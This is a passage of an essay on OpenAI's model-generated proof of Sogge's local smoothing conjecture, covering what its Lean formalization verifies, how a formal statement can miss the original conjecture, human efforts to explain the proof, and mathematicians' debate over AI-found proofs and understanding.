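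Those accounts also contain no prompt, no figure for computing time or cost, and no record of failed attempts. OpenAI had disclosed more about ten proofs it released in August. According to a passage quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, it put the total cost of finding them at roughly $2,000. People had prepared those manuscripts with the model's help, and each solution came with the model's narration of its thinking.

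OpenAI reported that the results in its 6 October release took an average of three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing each. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost at between $100 and $1,000 per result. They also report that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so including the failures would raise the cost per solution. Only ten of the proofs came with prompts and summaries of the model's attempts.

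The average is a poor guide to how long the local smoothing proof took. OpenAI noted that its strongest result of 6 October, a theorem about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, did not come from the standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer that that proof took much more than three hours. Local smoothing was also a famous problem, so OpenAI may have treated it as a special case too.

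The published dates show when the model finished the proof but not when it started. They therefore do not establish that local smoothing fits 爱范儿's claim that AI needed only a few days for problems that had occupied people for decades. OpenAI had a manuscript on the three-dimensional case in September, so its work on the problem began at least several weeks before 18 October. The model may or may not have had that manuscript when it wrote the later proof.

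It is also unclear how much people contributed. Someone at OpenAI might have given the model only the statement of the conjecture, or might have suggested an approach or selected the best of many attempts. The extent of human help doesn't affect whether the theorem is true, but it does affect how strongly the proof supports claims about what the model can do by itself.

### What a Lean check guarantees

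A Lean file contains a theorem, written in a formal language, and a proof that derives it from definitions, earlier theorems and a few basic axioms. A small program called the kernel checks every step and rejects the proof if any step does not follow. The kernel applies the same rules whether a person or a model wrote the file, so nobody has to trust OpenAI's model to trust the derivation.

Kernel checking is especially useful for this proof because few people know both of the fields it combines. A harmonic analyst who reads the write-up may have little experience with quaternionic determinants, and a specialist in Monge–Ampère equations may never have worked on local smoothing. The kernel checks the arguments from both fields, including the places where one uses a result from the other.

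A year earlier, a complete Lean version of the proof after one day would have been surprising. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a column on AI and mathematics, describes the rapid change. In May 2026, researchers at Meta published formal versions of 26 textbooks that turned out to contain many errors. In early September, Anthropic used a large team of AI agents to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, with about 13 million lines of code, and experts accepted the result. By November, Anthropic could do the same in 30 hours.

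The Lean kernel checks the formal proof but not the write-up. The two are separate texts, so a mistake in one need not occur in the other. If the write-up contains a wrong constant, the formal theorem may still be correct, because its proof may use a different constant or avoid that step. The write-up may also contain stronger estimates than the formal theorem.

*Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026), for example, compared OpenAI's manuscript disproving the Exponential Time Hypothesis with the description of its Lean version. For a formula with n variables, the Lean theorem bounds the running time by 2 to a power of order n(log log n)²/√(log n), times a polynomial factor. The manuscript's bound has only one factor of log log n. Both bounds contradict the hypothesis, but only the weaker one is described as checked in Lean.

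The critical annular estimate is sharper than Sogge's conjecture because it loses only an explicit power of log R. A formal proof of the conjecture would not confirm this power unless it also included the annular estimate as a theorem.

OpenAI's early December release has the same feature on a larger scale. Its six papers are about spaces that have the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted a proof that one such space exists, while the papers assert that there are infinitely many.

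### What a reader must still confirm

A proof that the kernel accepts may still rely on extra assumptions, and its formal statement may not mean what its title suggests.

Lean can help with the first. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes such an inspection for OpenAI's August proofs. The ten main files contained no "sorry", a placeholder that lets Lean continue past a missing proof. They declared no new axioms, relying only on the three standard ones, and did not use a command that relies on compiled code outside the kernel. The repository also included material for rechecking the proofs with an independent kernel.

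Anyone can repeat these tests on the local smoothing proof. InternetUA's *Зламав гіпотезу 1991 року* (2026) links to the proof's documentation, a file named 079.md in the Lean part of the repository. Lean also has a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on, including those in imported files.

That list does not include assumptions in the theorem itself. For example, a formal statement could begin, "If the auxiliary equation has a smooth solution on every fiber, then …". The kernel could accept a complete proof of this statement with only the standard axioms, even without a proof that such a solution exists. Someone therefore has to check that the theorem's hypotheses contain only the conditions in Sogge's conjecture.

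It is harder to check that the formal statement matches what Sogge wrote in 1991, because Lean cannot compare the two. noze points out that a mistranslation produces no error message, only a theorem that is "true and off target". Several small changes to the local smoothing statement would have this effect.

The order of the quantifiers matters most. The conjecture is that one constant C works for every function f. If the formal statement instead let C depend on f, it would be almost trivial. For a nonzero Schwartz function, both sides of the inequality are finite and the right side is positive, so C could be their ratio.

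The type of number also matters. Lean rounds down when it divides whole numbers, so 3/4 becomes 0 unless the file specifies real numbers. In three dimensions at p = 4, the required loss is

(n−1)/2 − n/p = 1 − 3/4 = 1/4.

With rounding, it would become 1 − 0 = 1. The resulting inequality would be true but not new, because Peral's estimate already gives a loss of 1/2 at every fixed time.

The exponent p must range over all real numbers from 2 upward. A theorem restricted to whole-number exponents would omit the hardest case for every n ≥ 4, where the critical exponent lies strictly between 2 and 3. Interpolating between p = 2 and p = 3 could not recover that case.

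Other differences are harmless. Lean's mathematical library defines the Fourier transform with e^(−2πix·ξ) instead of e^(−ix·ξ). If the formal statement kept the multiplier e^(−it|ξ|), the wave would move at speed 1/(2π) instead of 1, but stretching space by a factor of 2π would restore the speed and change only the constant C. A reader has to recognize which changes of convention affect only the constant.

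Such checks require knowledge of both Lean and the conjecture, but they take far less time than checking the whole proof. Leech and colleagues note that the formal statement of OpenAI's theorem on the Riemann zeta function is nine lines long and uses the library's existing definition of that function. The statement of local smoothing needs more preparation because it must include correct definitions of the half-wave propagator, the Sobolev norm and the average over space and time.

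Soon after the announcement, Brendan Hassett, a mathematician at Brown University, said the result appeared well founded but stressed that he had not checked the Lean proof. His comment appears in IT之家's (2026) summary of interviews from The Verge, *OpenAI宣布三项重大科学突破，科研界却不满其成果发布方式*. Sogge, Guth, Hong Wang, Zahl, Ruixiang Zhang and Tao, whose work is closest to the problem, do not appear to have published assessments of the proof by early December.

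By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs it released on 6 October and repaired 14 others, which shows why the Lean version matters. Leech and colleagues found that 42 percent of the results had complete Lean proofs, and according to the repository, some of the others "could have issues". They also wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. The local smoothing proof had a Lean version from the day of its release, so the remaining doubt was more about whether its formal statement matched the conjecture than about the argument.

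### Rewriting the proof for people

Xiangyu Wang's guide followed in November. Wang wrote it for harmonic analysts who might not know quaternionic Monge–Ampère equations, and arranged it to get them to the main idea quickly. On a first reading, they can take for granted the properties of the current, the quaternionic algebra and the existence theorem for the auxiliary equation. According to Wang, the core of the argument is the energy balance and the estimates that relate the energy to the wave's size.

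Wang had used earlier methods to improve the results for curved spaces, and so was well placed to judge the proof against such methods. The guide also traces several of the proof's ideas to earlier work.

Wang also used AI to prepare the guide. According to its disclosure, ChatGPT and Claude worked at Wang's direction to expand explanations of unfamiliar material, edit the text, add figures, and relate parts of the argument to wave packets and induction on scales. These comparisons may be the most helpful part of the guide for specialists, since they explain a new proof in familiar terms.

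A broader effort began on 24 October, two days before OpenAI announced the theorem. In *oai-math-revised*, Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) invited students, professors and amateurs to improve the papers in OpenAI's repository. They said the write-ups can be difficult to understand and their citations can be incomplete. They also asked for volunteers to review papers in each field. The project has its own public repository, and Tao published the invitation as a guest post on his blog.

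The project started with the 6 October papers, but its aims also cover local smoothing, which is in the same collection. Missing citations are a practical problem as well as a discourtesy. A reader who knows that the existence theorem for the auxiliary equation belongs to a theory Alesker developed can look up that theory, compare the assumptions and see what is new.

Such connections can be hard to foresee. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), which covers the earlier release, Roman Sauer recognized a technique from his own papers in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems. The technique replaces a curved space with an object from ergodic theory, the study of the long-term behavior of dynamical systems. Sauer called the solutions "deeply creative" and was stunned that the same idea had worked in both.

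Follow-up papers have also tested parts of the local smoothing argument, including Ma and Zhu's on the auxiliary equation and Temur's, which uses the current. Neither paper fully checks OpenAI's proof, but an error in the corresponding part of the argument would probably have caused problems in that paper.

### The dispute over understanding

In the announcement, OpenAI described its manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" that mathematicians and scientists still had to turn into understanding. Hunt reports that OpenAI does not seek academic credit for discoveries made by its internal models. This separates finding a proof from the other work mathematicians usually do, such as explaining the proof, relating it to earlier ideas and answering questions about it.

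Many mathematicians object to that separation. Henry Cohn, a mathematician at MIT, had set out the reasons a month earlier in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (Cohn, 2026). He argues that the main value of solving an open problem is the insight the solution provides. To gain that insight, people have to question the argument and reconstruct it for themselves, which is much harder when the proof is obscure. In Cohn's view, an impenetrable solution is "barely progress at all", even if it is correct.

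Cohn's example is Shinichi Mochizuki's purported proof of the abc conjecture, a problem in number theory. Even if the proof is valid, the mathematical community has never fully understood it, so it has had little influence. The local smoothing proof differs because Lean settles whether its steps are correct, which mathematicians could not settle for Mochizuki's papers by reading them, and because Wang published a readable account within weeks.

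Cohn also points out that mathematicians get less credit for clarifying a discovery than for making it, even when they understand it better. If models produce many more proofs, this clarifying work will be a larger part of mathematics. Wang's guide and the oai-math-revised project are examples, and both depend on people choosing to work on a theorem that someone else has already announced.

Lean does not remove this difficulty. *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, an essay on Henry Yuen's website, criticizes the manuscript of an earlier OpenAI proof in quantum computing for explaining routine preparations at length and introducing the crucial step deep in the paper without comment. The author accepts that there is a Lean proof, but objects that it "doesn't give me any understanding". A formal proof breaks every step into small pieces, and its format does not separate the main idea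 from the routine steps.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson shares the concern for human understanding, but rejects the idea that mathematicians should only receive answers they have requested. The Association for Human Mathematics had condemned the 6 October release with the words "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) responds by imagining the mathematician G. H. Hardy saying much the same to Srinivasa Ramanujan, who sent him unexpected formulas. Aaronson expects that people who understand the new ideas in a correct proof will find further uses for them.

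Someone can admire a theorem and still worry that students will lose the problems they used to learn from, so the division was not simply between supporters and opponents of AI. The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026) described both excitement about faster discovery and alarm about peer review, research culture and the value of graduate study. The researchers in IT之家's summary also considered the October results important, but they were tired of the stream of announcements and questioned why OpenAI should choose the experts who would manage them.

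Lean did most of the verification before the public had heard of the proof, and mathematicians have since explained the argument and built on it. So far, this suggests a different change from the one 爱范儿 predicted, which was that mathematicians would now verify AI proofs instead of finding their own. The mathematicians' work supports Aaronson's expectation that a correct proof can lead to further ideas. It is also compatible with Cohn's view, because it required people to work out what the proof does.

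They understand less about how one might have discovered it. Wang presents Serre's inequality as a precedent, not as the model's source. The model might have started from that inequality, from Kaiser's conserved current or from an unrelated calculation. A narration like the ones OpenAI released in August might have helped mathematicians learn from the choice of method as well as the finished argument.
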